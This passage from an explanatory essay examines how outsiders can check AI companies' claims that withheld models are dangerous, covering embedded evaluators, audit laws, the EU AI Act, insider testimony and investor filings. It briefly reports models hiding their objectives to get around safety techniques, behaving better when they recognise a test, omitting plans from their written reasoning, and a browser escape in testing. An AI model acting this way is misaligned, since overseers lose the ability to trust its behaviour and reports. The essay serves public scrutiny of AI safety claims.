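| METR at Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk team sees | Its own findings without approval; Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrower review | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
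| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and the company's own alignment tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some of its findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will have six weeks of access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning. But the agreement stops Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, so the public can't use its findings to check claims about them. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company.

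Transluce acknowledges these limits and writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and workspace. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly what its team of six could not examine during its four months at the company. If such a disclosure showed that OpenAI had refused access to the records most relevant to a claim, readers would know to discount the claim.

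Critics said that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. If Apollo is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time.

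Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but agreed that the terms did not meet the September pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. That work could make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much help in judging the company's claims about them.

Anthropic's arrangements have a different weakness, which is that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but METR's findings deserve more weight if the two disagree.

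Anthropic compared its arrangement to that of supervisors who work inside large banks, according to Elbadil. The comparison is generous, because both AI companies can let their agreements lapse, whereas a bank cannot remove supervisors whose conclusions it dislikes.

### What the law can require

The White House accord of September 2026 does little to change this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, so the pledge may have had some effect. But it is voluntary, and a company can still choose an undemanding auditor and give it narrow questions.

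A law can remove some of those choices. Illinois's audit law requires outside review instead of leaving it to the developer's goodwill. California's register of AI auditors addresses the problem that almost anyone can claim to be one. Audits are most useful for checking a developer's proposed remedy, because an auditor can find out whether the company has the safeguards it describes and follows its own rules. An auditor who checks only procedures learns much less about whether the model is dangerous.

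The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict the model or take it off the market. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company that exaggerated a danger would have to repeat the claim to officials who could ask for the test results.

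These powers mostly cover models that a company puts on the European market. A model with access restricted to certain paying customers in Europe probably counts as being on the market, but one that the developer uses only for its own research may not. The Commission could therefore find it easier to examine GPT-Rosalind, for example, than the unreleased models that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI in November.

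Lawsuits can also bring out evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI will be able to dispute that allegation, but a court can order a company to hand over internal records, including ones that an embedded evaluator might have requested but not received. Lawsuits are slow, so they are more likely to settle arguments about past models than to help with a new one.

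Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more direct solution in 2021, a neutral board that would help decide how developers release their models. In most of the cases since 2019, the developer ran the tests, judged the risk and decided what to withhold. A board could separate these roles. It could tell the public whether the evidence supported a developer's warning without publishing details useful to attackers. If it examined many companies' models, it could also record whose warnings had been accurate.

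The board would need members who understand the models but have no financial stake in the industry, and such people are scarce. It would also need a way to get access to the models. If it depended on invitations, it would see only the models developers chose to show it, and a company that disliked its advice could ignore it. Legal powers would make it more like a regulator, and would raise the usual worry that the largest companies would come to influence it.

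### Insiders and statements under legal liability

Employees can sometimes reveal things an outside test cannot, such as whether a company believes its own warnings. If executives called a model dangerous while staff privately thought it was harmless, a few credible witnesses could expose the claim as advertising. But many of the unnamed insiders who spoke to Axios in November thought the danger was greater than the companies had said.

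Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The State of AI. He put the chance above 10% within the decade. His statement is good evidence that the fear inside Anthropic is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the estimate is right. It also concerns future systems, so it does not help anyone judge a particular withheld model.

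OpenAI fired three safety employees that autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever side is right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from interviews if employees think talking could get them fired.

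A company's statements are more reliable when it can be sued for getting them wrong. Investors can sue over misleading statements in Anthropic's prospectus, so the prospectus is a useful check on the company's public warnings. If the company had called its models dangerous in blog posts but told investors the risks were small, one of the two statements would have been misleading.

Anthropic instead repeated its warnings to investors in its S-1 filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a passage about increasingly autonomous systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company says it makes judgement calls about whether models are safe to release, and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict.

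A long list of risks in a company's filing is weak evidence of danger, because lawyers have reason to include every risk they can think of. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400, although quantum computers are not generally expected to threaten human survival.

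Readers can learn more from statements about what has already happened than from predictions. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. A company would struggle to defend that statement in court without evidence. The disclosure also matters for every other method of checking, because it describes a reason tests may fail.

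### When a model can recognise a test

Testers usually assume that a model behaves the same in a test as it would elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now distinguish tests from other settings more often. Apollo Research and OpenAI have found that a model's awareness of being evaluated or overseen affects its behavior. Anthropic warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline".

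This problem affects positive and negative results differently. If a model breaks out of a protected browser in a test, it can do so, whatever it believed about the situation. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have held back. Tests are therefore better at confirming a claim that a model is capable than at refuting one. In tests for misalignment, a model may behave well only because it noticed it was being watched. Bad behaviour is usually real, so it gives a developer stronger grounds for withholding a model than good behaviour gives for releasing one.

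Evaluators can partly get around this by studying what models do in ordinary work. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their controls during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would reveal this. Only the developer has records of that use, so this method depends on access even more than ordinary testing does. It also fails if a model learns to leave its plans out of its written reasoning, as some of the Axios sources said the most advanced models sometimes did.

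Tests can also become too easy. Once a model gets every question right, the score no longer shows how much more it can do or how far ahead it is of the next model. GPT-6 Astra reached that point on ExploitBench, and OpenAI had to write a harder test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". New tests take time and money to build, and if only the developer can afford them, outsiders will again depend on it for evidence.

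### Questions to ask about a new danger claim

Someone who reads that a company has withheld a model as too dangerous can ask these questions, roughly in this order:

1. **What did the company itself say the model can do?** Headlines are often stronger than the statement, and "we cannot rule out" is weaker than "it can".
2. **How often was the model wrong, and how did older models or people do on the same test?** If the company published neither figure, would publishing them have helped an attacker?
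3. **Has anyone outside the company tested the model?** If so, find out who chose the tests, who paid, and whether the company could block or edit the report.
4. **What can people already do without it?** Look at rival models, downloadable models and older tools.
5. **Does any evidence connect the ability to actual harm?** An experiment that compares people with and without the model is better than a test score.
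6. **Would withholding the model stop the harm described?** Limiting customers does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company.
7. **What is the company giving up?** A long delay for a model it could have sold widely is more convincing than a short one for a model it could not afford to run.
8. **When will outsiders be able to find out if the claim was false?** A company that names a date, or publishes hashes of its evidence, has made it harder to escape the answer.
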